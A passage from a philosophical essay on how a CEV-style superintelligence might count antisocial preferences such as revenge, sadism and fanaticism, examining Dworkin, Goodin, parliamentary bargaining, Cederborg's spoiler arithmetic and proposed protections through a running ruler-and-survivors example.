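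Dworkin later offered a stronger argument, about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. The utilitarian weighs everyone's wishes equally because she believes this is the right way to treat people. The Nazi's theory contradicts that belief, so Dworkin argues that she cannot be neutral about his wish. Chang replies that the same logic would exclude every political belief that isn't utilitarian, including John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice. He also sees no strict contradiction in her counting the Nazi's wish while thinking him wrong, though she would then become something of a pollster.

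The ruler does surprisingly well under Dworkin's rule. His wishes to keep his palace and his dinners and to stay out of prison are personal preferences, so they count in full. A survivor's wish that he lose all this because of what he did is an external preference, so it doesn't count. Her wish to be safe counts, but a superintelligence could keep her safe and still leave him in the palace. If everyone were safe and the 360 points in favour of punishing him came entirely from external preferences, that total would fall to zero, and the ruler's own 10 points against punishment would be enough to spare him.

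External preferences also include kind ones, such as a survivor's wish for justice for her murdered brother. Harsanyi eventually accepted Dworkin's broader exclusion, which covers altruistic wishes too. Under that exclusion, nobody's wishes on behalf of the 20 dead would count.

Chang keeps Dworkin's distinction but thinks he takes it too far. Dworkin would ignore even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang would count moral beliefs when they shape the believer's own life, and ignore them when she wants to impose them on unwilling people. A survivor could refuse to live next door to the ruler because of what he did, but she couldn't have him imprisoned for it.

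### Laundering

In *Laundering preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter, such as a right not to be tortured, blocks a result no matter how many people want it, while an input filter excludes certain wishes from the count. Goodin prefers input filters because a state that adds up its citizens' wishes to humiliate someone has already insulted him, even if his rights then prevent the humiliation. A torture survivor might well agree if an AI told her that it had counted the ruler's desire to torture her again, even if that desire was narrowly outvoted.

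Goodin hopes to justify such filters from people's own preferences, without bringing in an outside moral standard. He gives five grounds.

- *Bad choices.* People often choose in ignorance, and their choices then misrepresent what they want.
- *Mutual forbearance.* Each person gives up his meddlesome wishes on condition that everyone else does too.
- *Stated wishes about wishes.* Someone may wish that he didn't want what he wants, like Fred, who would rather not hate.
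- *Unstated wishes about wishes.* A person's other desires may imply that a certain wish should fail, whether or not he admits it.
- *The logic of adding up.* Harsanyi's argument from goodwill belongs here.

From the fourth ground, Goodin develops an argument about sadists based on Hegel's paradox of the master and the slave. A sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog because other people recognise that a man has greater dignity. If public policy reduced the man to the level of a dog, the extra satisfaction would disappear. The sadist therefore needs society to respect his victims, and it serves him best by refusing his demands. But he might still want society to respect everybody while giving him one person to abuse in private. The argument also doesn't apply to a sadist like Caligula if he simply enjoys hearing people scream.

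Mutual forbearance seems unfair when applied to the hundred. The ruler would give up his wish to torture the survivors, and they would give up their wish to punish him, but he has already acted on his wish.

Goodin adds that people launder their own wishes when they decide things together. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests mattered more to them as meetings went on. A survivor who wanted the ruler to scream might likewise ask for a trial by the end of a meeting. But an enforcer who enjoys hurting people might learn from the same meeting to say that his victims deserve it.

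### Malice or moral judgement?

In 2013 Michelle Knight spoke at the sentencing of Ariel Castro, who had imprisoned, raped and tortured her for eleven years. "I spent 11 years in hell," she told him. "Now your hell is just beginning." She also said that the death penalty would be an easy way out that he didn't deserve.

In *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* (2014), the legal scholar Ken Levy asks readers to imagine a governor sending much the same words as Knight's to a mayor who has defied him. The message would end the governor's career, yet hardly anyone condemns Knight. Levy concludes that people who disapprove of vengeance in general accept it once they learn what provoked it. He thinks they are right to accept it, because vengeance shows "a deep valuation of victims". He also raises an awkward comparison with Nelson Mandela, though, who spent sixteen more years in captivity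 than Knight and never spoke of his captors like that.

Most retributivists are less sympathetic to revenge than Levy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal theorist George Fletcher, who says retributivism is not the same as revenge, just as love is not the same as lust. But these retributivists share Levy's view that a victim's anger can contain a judgement, and several have tried to say what that judgement is.

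P. F. Strawson observes in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that if someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you would resent the contempt in a way you wouldn't resent the accident. Resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference behind an act, and it usually fades when you learn that the person was pushed. Sadism doesn't depend on the victim's intentions. Strawson also describes an "objective" attitude, in which one treats a person as someone to manage or cure. An AI that handled a survivor's anger purely as a symptom would be taking that attitude towards her.

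In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), Jeffrie Murphy argues that resentment defends self-respect, and that someone who never resents being wronged probably lacks it. Jean Hampton, his co-author, holds that a wrongdoer treats his victim as beneath him, and that punishment brings him down and denies that he is above her. She distinguishes wanting such punishment from malicious hatred, in which a person tries to raise herself by lowering someone else. She thinks this hatred defeats itself, because there is no glory in beating a person one has made contemptible. By this distinction, a survivor's wish would be malicious if she wanted the ruler brought below her level rather than down to it.

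Michael Moore takes seriously the suspicion that a desire for justice may really be cruelty or envy. He therefore asks people to imagine having committed a murder. If they would feel so guilty that they thought they deserved to suffer, envy and cruelty towards others can't explain that judgement, because it is about themselves. He thinks it would be condescending to deny that other murderers deserve the same.

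Moore's test works well against sadists, who seldom want to change places with their victims, but it fails against a sincere fanatic, who may well say that he too would deserve to be burned if he were a heretic.

### If nobody deserves to suffer

Derk Pereboom argues in *Living without Free Will* (2001) that nobody deserves to suffer in the sense retributivists need. His argument uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

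1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment.
2. They programmed him at the beginning of his life and then left him alone.
3. His family and community trained him so rigorously as a child that he had no chance to turn out differently.
4. He is an ordinary man, in a world where earlier physical causes determine everything he does.

Most people will agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first version. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any version and the next, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth either. He thinks adding chance wouldn't make Plum deserve blame, since Plum doesn't control chance events. Pereboom would still call the killing wrong and confine dangerous people, much as a state quarantines carriers of a disease.

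If Pereboom is right that nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done, a survivor with a retributive preference is mistaken, as Fred was about box A, and she might drop the wish if she knew more. So might the fanatic who thinks that heretics deserve torment. This argument is attractive because the AI could remove both wishes without deciding whose morality is better. Caligula's wish would remain, because it doesn't depend on a belief that anyone deserves to suffer.

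But one can also start from the fourth version, where Plum seems plainly responsible, and argue that he may be responsible in the first as well, provided that he still reasons and acts on his own desires. Philosophers haven't settled this, so an AI that removed the survivors' wish because of Pereboom's argument would be taking a side. Experiments can't settle it either, because they can show only whether people who stop believing in free will also stop wanting punishment.

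### The filter dilemma

Suppose extrapolation leaves the 30 survivors with three wishes. Ten want revenge, ten believe that the ruler deserves prison, and ten want only to be safe from him. Of the ten people in the ruler's camp, one enforcer enjoys hurting people, and the other nine, including the ruler, sincerely believe that the survivors are heretics who deserve torment.

| Wish | Exclude only malice, as Harsanyi first proposed | Exclude all external preferences, as Dworkin proposed | Exclude hostile wishes unless they express a moral belief |
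|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge (10 survivors) | Out | Out | Out, unless Levy is right |
| Deserved prison (10 survivors) | Unclear | Out | In |
| Safety (10 survivors) | In | In | In |
| Torment for heretics (9 of the ruler's camp) | Unclear | Out | In |
| Pleasure in hurting (1 enforcer) | Out | Out | Out |

Dworkin's filter protects the survivors from the fanatics, but it also removes the wishes of 20 survivors, half of which were beliefs about justice. The AI would then find that only ten survivors want anything done about the ruler, and that making him harmless would satisfy them all.

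If the filter doesn't exclude moral beliefs, ten survivors can again ask for the punishment they think he deserves, and the nine fanatics can ask for the punishment they think the survivors deserve. The fanatics might well lose the vote, but their wish to torment people would be counted in the same way as a wish for a fair trial.

Harsanyi's original filter doesn't settle whose wishes to discount, because "sheer" malice may not motivate either group. The fanatic can say that he bears heretics no ill will and is only doing his duty, and the survivor can say the same about the ruler.

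A natural repair is to count beliefs about desert only if they support proportionate punishment of guilty people. The fanatic will answer that heresy is the worst of crimes and that torment is exactly proportionate. Some of his reasons may be factual claims that better information could refute, such as that a god commands the torment. If his belief doesn't depend on anything the AI can check, the AI can overrule him only by deciding that heresy isn't a crime, which is the kind of moral verdict Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to write in. The consent rule avoids judging the fanatic's beliefs, but it also gives the ruler a say in whether the survivors' wish to punish him counts.

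Even with a perfect definition, the AI would have to separate mixed motives. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from the willingness to punish people who break social norms. In either case, someone may accept a loss to make another person worse off, so the difference is her motive. An AI that can read minds might be able to tell these motives apart. But Knight spoke of hell and of what Castro deserved in the same statement, and there may be no fact about how much of her wish was vengeance.

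### Antisocial preferences in AI alignment

Among AI researchers, Stuart Russell largely sides with Harsanyi in *Human Compatible* (2019) and would let designers bias their systems against people who want others to suffer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists antisocial preferences among the difficulties of building AI systems to satisfy human preferences. It points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so even an ideally coherent Caligula could satisfy it.

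"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate those standards. The paper also objects that current methods of combining preferences mix up people's judgements about a particular norm with what they want all things considered. If the two were separated, an AI could take into account the judgement of a survivor of a ruler's torture that torturers should stand trial, without also counting her wish to hear the ruler scream.

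The fanatic also has a judgement about a norm, that heretics should burn, and the ruler has an obvious stake in any negotiation about torturers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can leave some of this to human institutions because they envision many AI systems with limited roles, whereas a superintelligence carrying out CEV would have to decide it for everyone.

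## How bargaining rules can reward the wish to harm

If the filters fail, some people's extrapolated volitions will still include a wish to hurt others, and the AI will have to combine that wish with everyone else's. The version of CEV on Arbital does this through bargaining, which lets a small group give way on most questions to protect what matters most to it. That looks safer than a plain vote, but a small group that wants to hurt people can also extract large concessions from those who fear it.

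### A parliament in one person's head

Philosophers designed the procedure for a different purpose, which was to help someone decide what to do when she doesn't know which moral theory is correct. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), Nick Bostrom suggested that she imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she finds it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives 90% to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that she should maximise the sum of happiness, she will live mostly for herself. But she might donate part of her income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up nearly everything else for that.

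Under ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates would have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates falsely believe that a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Ten votes in a hundred then look like a 10% chance of winning, which gives other delegates a reason to make a deal with whoever holds them. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, and the delegates never find out.

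*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea more fully. In its example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60 firmly oppose pork, and ten of those object just as strongly to the linguine with clams. Nobody much minds the lentil curry, though few delegates would put it first. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, since each side wants to remove the dish it hates from the lottery.

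They count this as a strength of the method because even a large majority has a reason to make concessions until the lottery "contains no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". For Kira, the ballots to avoid are a pie and a plate of clams, so small concessions are enough to remove them.

Voting theorists already had a method called "random dictator", in which one voter picked by lot decides everything. Newberry and Ord resist the name for their own method because their delegates bargain first and may end up voting for a compromise. That distinction is fair, but what delegates will accept in a bargain depends on what they expect if it fails, and here they expect a random dictator. The *random-dictator baseline* is the rule that delegates bargain as if one person drawn by lot would decide everything if they failed to agree.

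### From theories to people

Arbital's page on CEV applies Bostrom's idea of a parliament to people. In *parliamentary CEV*, each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI will do. This arrangement lets a few people who care strongly about animals protect them from a majority that hardly cares.

The change of use matters because an AI that extrapolates humankind has to include everyone alive, whereas Kira chooses which theories to take seriously. She is unlikely to give even 1% weight to the theory that everyone else should suffer as much as possible.

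In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who also wrote the post about the Last Judge, showed what can follow. He assumes that the extrapolation has gone well and that each delegate represents its person perfectly. He also has the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build. Separate votes on separate questions can produce cycles, as the choice between trial, exile and amnesty did earlier, and Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament has this defect.

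In Cederborg's story, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and that the AI should hurt heretics as much as it can. Their delegates will vote for this maximum punishment unless somebody offers them something better. The heretics' delegates believe the lottery will decide the outcome, so they see even a few such votes as a real danger. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, and so would the heretics if the maximum is terrible enough. Both sides therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

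The lesser punishment can be almost anything, provided that the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's deliberately extreme illustration, the compromise is that the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then subjects each mind to 10^15 subjective years of the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend.

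The heretics voted for their own torment to avoid a risk of maximum punishment that existed only in the rules of the negotiation. The parliament takes whichever option has the most votes, so if they had refused to bargain and all voted for a pleasant future, they would have won by a wide margin.

### The arithmetic

A *spoiler* is someone who sincerely, not tactically, prefers outcomes that are terrible for others. Suppose that a share p of the population are spoilers and that everyone else agrees on which future is best. The non-spoilers assign a value of 1 to that future, 0 to there being nothing at all, and −H to the maximum punishment, so the punishment is H times as bad as the best future is good.

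If there is no deal, the delegates expect the best future with probability 1 − p and the punishment with probability p. To each person who is not a spoiler, the lottery is therefore worth:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−H) = (1 − p) − pH

Everyone who is not a spoiler will accept any deal worth more to them than the lottery. If one person in 100 is a spoiler and H is 100, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of the other 99. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather give up the whole future than face the lottery. If H is 10,000, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and they would accept a future 99 times as bad as the best one is good to avoid it.

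With one spoiler in 100, the lottery becomes worse than nothing once H passes 99. In general, the threshold is (1 − p)/p, where p is the proportion of spoilers, so rarer spoilers need a more frightening punishment. With one spoiler in a million, H would have to exceed about a million.

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism because a moral theory cannot gain influence just by claiming that more is at stake. The spoiler can't gain influence that way either. The formula doesn't include how badly he wants the punishment, and his power comes entirely from how much the others dread it. A victim's horror at the punishment therefore strengthens the spoiler's position, whereas it counted against the punishment in the simple sums used earlier for the hated minority.

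The formula optimistically assumes that the 99 agree among themselves. Suppose instead that each values the other 98 people's favourite futures at 0.5. With H at 100, the lottery is then worth 0.01 + 0.49 − 1 = −0.50 to each of them, so disagreement weakens their bargaining position against the spoiler. They could recover some of that strength by first making a deal with one another.

### If the spoiler has to share

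The worst figures also depend on the spoiler capturing the whole gain from a deal, which leaves everyone else barely better off than with the lottery. Bostrom's rules don't require that. If the two sides settle halfway between the lottery and the best future, the result is 0.495 with H at 100, or about half of paradise. With H at 10,000 it is −49.005, which is about half as bad as before but still horrific.

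A standard way to divide a gain in bargaining theory, devised by the mathematician John Nash, is to pick the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a weighted version, in which a party with 1% of the weight has 1% of the say in how to divide the gain. The paper applies this rule to moral theories, but the same rule can apply to the 99 and the spoiler.

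Suppose the spoiler can also enjoy something harmless. Owning the whole future without hurting anyone is worth half as much to him as tormenting everybody, and the others' best future is worth nothing to him. Each of the others values a share of the future in proportion to its size. The last column of the table shows the result.

| How bad the punishment is (H) | The spoiler captures the whole gain | They settle halfway | Weighted Nash rule, with harmless payment |
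|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.495 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | −4.005 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | −49.005 | 0 |

*What the deal is worth to each of the other 99 people, where 1 is the best future and 0 is nothing.*

When H is 100, the weighted rule nearly eliminates the problem, and the others keep 97% of the future. When H is 10,000, the spoiler gets all of it, even though he has only 1% of the weight. More generally, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that a party with 1% can get its favourite option if the large party "has a very weak bargaining position", meaning that it would lose far more than the small one if the talks failed. They call their approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than simply adding up values, though not immune.

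An exception is the spoiler whose preferences are exactly opposed to everyone else's. Any deal that the others prefer to the lottery is worse for him than the lottery, so the two sides have nothing to trade. He votes for the maximum punishment, the 99 vote for the best future, and they win. Parliamentary CEV therefore favours a spoiler who will settle for less than the worst outcome for the others.

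### The ruler and the survivors

The ruler could be the one spoiler among the hundred people in the running example. If he sincerely wants everyone else in torment, and the others think this 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good, he is in the position shown in the last row of the table. A powerless hermit with the same wish would be in the same position, because it doesn't depend on having an army.

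A more ordinary ruler only wants to keep ruling from his palace. The others might value that future at −2, since they have already lived under his rule. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 to them, so they would give up at most 0.03 to avoid the risk. This rule can therefore give the future to a tyrant who wants agony for everyone, but it gives very little to one who wants power and comfort.

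The same reasoning applies to victims. Suppose two survivors each have one vote in a lottery of 100. If the first survivor's vote were drawn, she would put the ruler on trial and send him to prison, which he values at −10. The second would have him tormented without end, which he values at −10,000. Compared with a future he values at 1, the first survivor's vote makes the lottery worse for him by 0.01 × 11 = 0.11, and the second's by 0.01 × 10,001 = 100.01. He would therefore give up about 900 times as much to change the second survivor's vote. She could demand a full confession, everything he owns and his support on every other question, while the first survivor, who asked only for justice, would have little to bargain with.

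The first survivor may still get her trial, since the other survivors and many bystanders may vote for it. But she can rely only on those votes, while the second survivor also gets bargaining power from the ruler's fear.

Even the second survivor has much less bargaining power than a ruler who hates everybody. His wish threatens 99 people, while hers threatens only him, and he has one vote to offer in return. She can get more only from people who can't bear to see even him tormented. A kind bystander who valued his endless torment at −100 would give up as much as 1.01 to prevent it, while a bystander who didn't care about him would give up nothing. The most merciful people in the parliament would therefore make some of the concessions needed to persuade her to give up her revenge.

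### Wishes and threats

All of this concerns sincere wishes, but rulers more often make threats that they would prefer not to carry out. A ruler who says he will burn the capital unless he gets an amnesty probably doesn't want a burnt capital. If the talks fail in parliamentary CEV, his delegate will vote for him to get the palace, which is what he actually wants. Voting to burn the city would waste what the delegate believes is a real chance of getting the palace, so the other delegates can ignore the threat.

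This depends on the delegates being unable to bluff or to bind themselves in advance. Bostrom's short description leaves this open. Newberry and Ord suggest that we could stipulate that delegates have no incentive to misrepresent their preferences, much as we stipulate that they don't know how the vote really works. An AI that reads each person's volition directly could presumably enforce the first stipulation.

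Blocking tactical threats removes the usual source of a tyrant's bargaining power, but it does nothing about a fanatic who actually wants to do the harm he threatens. It also gives an armed ruler a reason to object to the project before it starts, because the procedure would make his currently effective threats useless.

Nobody can fake a wish to harm in front of an AI that reads minds, but a movement could try to instill a sincere one. Parents who raised their children to hate outsiders would increase the children's bargaining leverage if the hatred survived extrapolation.

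### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital that credits Cederborg and accepts his objection. He imagines that 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. He concludes that such people "can steal the entire future". His example is the first row of the table, where the lottery is worth −0.01 and the other 99% would give up everything to escape it.

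Yudkowsky calls the condition that makes this possible "negative skew". With the same resources, an enemy can make someone's life worse by 100 units, while a friend can improve it by at most one. He considers the objection more than enough reason not to start from the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

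The skew may not be strong. People today can probably suffer more intensely than they can enjoy, but a superintelligence might be able to create joys as great as any agony. If H were 1, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and one spoiler in 100 could extract at most 0.02. Extrapolation might also leave very few spoilers. With only one among eight billion people, H would have to be about eight billion before the lottery became worse than nothing. But nobody knows how large H is, and given Cederborg's point about the AI's inventiveness, it could be enormous. Under this baseline, the deal people would accept gets worse without limit as H grows.

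Changing the baseline is harder than it sounds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list two other natural candidates. One is the "anti-utopia" point, at which each party gets the worst result available to it. This would make the problem worse, because the 99 would bargain as if the maximum punishment were certain. On the assumptions behind the last column of the table, the spoiler would get the whole future once H exceeded 99, compared with about 9,800 under the random-dictator baseline.

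The other candidate for the fallback is that nothing happens if the talks fail. That takes H out of the calculation, which is a large improvement. But for the hundred people, "nothing happens" could mean that the ruler keeps his palace and his enforcers. The survivors would then have to bargain from the situation his crimes created. Someone could specify a fairer fallback in which he has already lost power, but he would hardly regard that as neutral.

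### Other ways of counting

Cederborg thinks the underlying problem, which is more general than the lottery, is that nobody in the parliament has a meaningful say over which wishes about them the AI adopts. Bill is in the same position in Cederborg's post about the Last Judge. Cederborg argues that this holds for any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, and that nearly everyone should therefore oppose building one. He offers a consent rule to show that the problem is avoidable. The story of the fanatics doesn't support so broad a conclusion, since a person without influence may still do well among people who wish her well. The conclusion is more persuasive if other sensible rules also fail, and Cederborg examined some of them in a 2025 post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*.

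Any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion can reward the wish to harm. The criterion requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Cederborg's counterexample is a majority of 51% that wants to hurt the other 49%. If the ruler, his 9 enforcers and 41 of the bystanders all rank the torment of everyone else above any other future, torment wins each vote by 51 to 49, however much the 49 suffer, because the criterion depends only on rankings.

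This works only if the majority is solid. If two of the 51 would rather have a palace each, the 49 can propose a future with two new palaces and no torment, and win by 51 to 49. Many people with a mild dislike of their neighbours would probably accept such an offer, but fanatics would not. Deleting the lottery from parliamentary CEV creates the same problem. As Cederborg had already pointed out in 2023, any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else. Bostrom introduced the lottery to prevent this.

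The other rule, *variance normalisation*, does take into account how strongly people care. It rescales each person's values to have the same spread across the available options, then adds them up. This is meant to give everyone an equal say, so that nobody gains influence by claiming to feel everything a thousand times more strongly. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found it the most promising way to put rival moral theories on an equal footing.

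Cederborg's counterexample is one person with an all-or-nothing utility function, who wants a single outcome and is indifferent between all the others. Suppose there are a million options, and one of the hundred people assigns 1 to a particular future in which everyone else suffers and 0 to the rest. His values have a standard deviation of only about 0.001. To give them the same spread as everyone else's, the rule multiplies them by about 1,000, which puts his favourite about 1,000 units above every other option.

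Suppose the other 99 people's values are spread evenly from worst to best. After rescaling, the gap between the best and worst options is about 3.5 units for each of them, or about 343 in total. Even if all 99 rank his favourite option last, he wins by 1,000 to 343. With a hundred people, he wins in this way once there are more than about 118,000 options, and a superintelligence would have vastly more.

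The result depends on what else is on the list. If his favourite were the only terrible option, each of the other 99 people's dislike of it would stand out as sharply as his liking, and together they would easily defeat him. He wins because the list contains many futures about as bad as his, so none of them stands out for anyone else. The length of the list also matters, and somebody has to draw it up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how sensitive this kind of rescaling can be, using the example of a man who hands out charitable grants. Receiving an application for pointless experiments on rats, which nobody would choose, changes the rescaled differences between the serious applications.

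Variance normalisation gives more weight to people with narrow preferences, whatever those preferences are. A harmless eccentric who cared only about one particular statue would gain as much from it as the sadist. Among the survivors, one who would accept any fair trial gets an ordinary weight because many futures are acceptable to her, while one who will accept only a particular execution, on a particular morning and with herself present, could outweigh everyone else combined.

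## Proposed protections, and whom each protects

A better way of adding up wishes does little good if the wish to hurt people is still counted, so several writers have proposed excluding some people or wishes, or limiting what the AI may do with the result. Most of these protections would keep the survivors safe from the ruler if they worked as intended. They differ more on whether the survivors could still have him punished.

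### Choosing better people

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong post, proposes extrapolating only a small group of distinguished people, and suggests Nobel laureates, preferably without the Peace Prize winners. It argues on practical grounds that extrapolating everyone might first require scanning billions of brains in extreme detail, including those of people who refuse. A small group of similar people would also contradict each other less, so the AI would be more likely to find that they want something coherent. The post's moral argument is that people who have given their lives to science seem less likely than people in general to want to torture innocent beings for pleasure.

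One commenter replied that laureates differ from other people mostly in cleverness, which CEV already supplies by extrapolating what people would want if they thought better. He saw no reason to expect great scientists to be unusually good people. The post concedes that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

Yudkowsky had already called this kind of selection taking over the world by proxy, and asked whether anyone would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do it. The post answers that disenfranchising people matters very little compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and that the chosen few might later extend the procedure to everyone. It adds that al-Qaeda's candidates would be worse than humanity as a whole, while the laureates would be better. That is probably true, but al-Qaeda's programmers would say the same with the names reversed, and whoever had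 the AI would get their way.

Suppose the builders choose ten bystanders of good reputation from the hundred. The ruler and his enforcers lose their votes, as intended, but so do all 30 survivors. Whether he stands trial would then depend on ten people whom he never harmed and who kept their good reputations under his rule.

The comments also mention a random sample, or volunteers who pass a test for sociopathy. Ten people drawn at random from the hundred would include at least one survivor about 98% of the time, but would exclude everyone in the ruler's camp only about a third of the time. The test might catch the enforcer who enjoys hurting people, but would probably miss the other nine, who sincerely believe that the survivors are heretics.

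Each mistake is also more serious when the base is small. In parliamentary CEV, one spoiler among ten people has a one-in-ten chance of winning the imaginary lottery. The other nine would rather have nothing than face that lottery if the worst punishment is more than 9 times as bad as the best future is good. With one spoiler among a hundred people, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

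### A check by the people who built it

Arbital starts with everyone and adds a check against the kind of selfish majority that Yudkowsky worried about in 2004. He now supposes that 90% of people are like this, and that they would enjoy being God-Emperors so much that the other 10% would lose even in a parliament. He proposes three stages:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets that CEV vote yes or no. If the answer is yes, the AI carries out everyone's CEV.
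3. If the answer is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops whatever would act alone and without concern for others if it held unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback too, and a second no shuts the AI down.

The contributors cannot edit anything. The AI removes tactical reasons from their vote, such as hoping the fallback would suit them better, so they judge only whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow.

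Survivors of torture probably didn't contribute to the project, so they would have no say in this vote. The ruler might have paid for the computers, and if that amounted to half of all contributions, he would have half the voting weight. He couldn't vote no to extract a better deal, but he could if he sincerely found his own trial too horrible to allow. A future in which he keeps his palace and everyone else prospers might seem unfair to the other contributors but not horrify them, so it would pass.

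The fallback is harder on the ruler. Yudkowsky means it as poetic justice, since someone who thinks the strong may act without regard for others can hardly complain when others exclude him without asking. The AI would test the extrapolated ruler, who might be kinder, but the real one has already used unchecked power to kill 20 people.

The same rule might drop a survivor who will never forgive the ruler. Suppose that, given unchecked power, she would treat the other 98 people well and torment him forever. The rule discards any part of the extrapolation that would not "bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". She cares about nearly everyone's welfare but not about his, so whether the rule drops her depends on whether "others" has to include him.

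| What the person would do with unchecked power | If the AI drops only those who care about nobody | If the AI drops those who disregard anybody |
|---|---|---|
| A survivor would torment the ruler for ever and treat everyone else well | In | Out |
| A survivor would give him a fair trial and a proportionate sentence | In | In, if this counts as concern for him |
| The ruler would look after his family and enforcers, and nobody else | In | Out |
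| An enforcer would hurt everyone for pleasure | Out | Out |

The lenient reading includes the ruler, which defeats the purpose. The strict reading excludes the unforgiving survivor along with the man who tortured her. She could fairly object that the poetic justice doesn't fit her case, because she believes that her torturer forfeited her concern by what he did, not that the strong may do as they like. Unfortunately, a fanatic can make the same argument about heretics.

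Two features make the rule less harsh. Yudkowsky writes of dropping "weighted portions" of a person's decision process, so the AI might remove only the part of a survivor's process that deals with the ruler and keep what she wants for herself and the bystanders. The rule also considers what people would do, regardless of what they feel. A survivor full of hatred who would still give the ruler a fair trial has a good chance of remaining included, and the AI need not work out how much of her wish is malice. The rule is probably the most favourable of the protections for survivors who want a proportionate punishment, though it applies only if the contributors first reject everyone's CEV.

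### A say over wishes about oneself

Thomas Cederborg's consent rule, from *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, applies to preferences rather than people. A preference about someone counts only if it shows concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI's taking it into account. The rule protects everyone in the extrapolation base equally.

The rule works well against spoilers. A fanatic's wish to torment heretics is about the heretics, who would refuse, so his delegate can no longer vote for it. Suppose his remaining wish is the harmless one to own the whole future, which would leave everyone else with nothing. If one person in a hundred is like him, the lottery is worth 0.99 to each of the others, however bad the maximum punishment is. Without the rule, it would be worth −99.01 if the punishment were 10,000 times as bad as the best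 future is good.

Among the hundred, the rule blocks the ruler's wish to torture the survivors again. It also blocks his wish to command them, unless they approve. But he has the same right to refuse. In the earlier example, ten survivors wanted revenge and ten believed he deserved prison. Both wishes are about him, neither shows concern for his well-being, and he would presumably refuse both. The rule therefore removes the same 20 wishes as Dworkin's ban on external preferences, but unlike that ban, it keeps kind wishes.

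The other ten survivors want only to be safe. That wish is about themselves, so the ruler can't veto it, and the AI may confine him if that is the best way to protect them. The rule determines which preferences the AI adopts but gives nobody control over outcomes, as Cederborg stresses elsewhere. But a superintelligence would rarely need a prison to keep people safe. The AI gives full weight to the ruler's wish to stay free, because it is about himself, and no weight to anyone else's wish to see him locked up. If a discreet guard would keep the survivors safe, the AI has good reason to leave him in a comfortable house.

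A survivor who says she will never feel safe until the wrongdoer is behind bars is a harder case, because her wish is partly about her own peace of mind and partly about where he is. In a comment on Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), Cederborg admits that the rule is "very underspecified", and he expects designers to sort many borderline cases arbitrarily. He regards the rule as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

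The borderline cases include most demands for justice. A survivor could say that she wants to live in a country where torturers go to prison. On its face, her wish is about a country rather than any particular person. If it counts, the ruler may go to prison after all. But a fanatic could then say that he wants to live in a world without heretics, or that he wants the AI to be ethical, which in his view requires it to punish them. An AI that takes the words at face value would have to accept all three wishes. If it asks who would suffer, it would have to reject all three unless those people consent. Somebody has to decide in advance how the AI should read such wishes, and that decision determines much of what survivors can ask for.

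The exception for concern also needs interpreting. An inquisitor may say he burns heretics for the good of their souls. Cederborg relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, and nobody would call this concern for someone's well-being. It is less clear whether the ordinary meaning covers a survivor who thinks prison is the ruler's only chance of becoming a decent man.

The rule also treats a repentant wrongdoer worse than an unrepentant one. If extrapolation made the ruler remorseful, he might approve of the survivors' wish to punish him, and that wish would count, whereas if he felt no remorse, he would be fully protected. Because the rule covers only people in the extrapolation base, the 20 dead could not veto, for example, a wish by the ruler that history books call them traitors, though the survivors' wishes about the dead also count.

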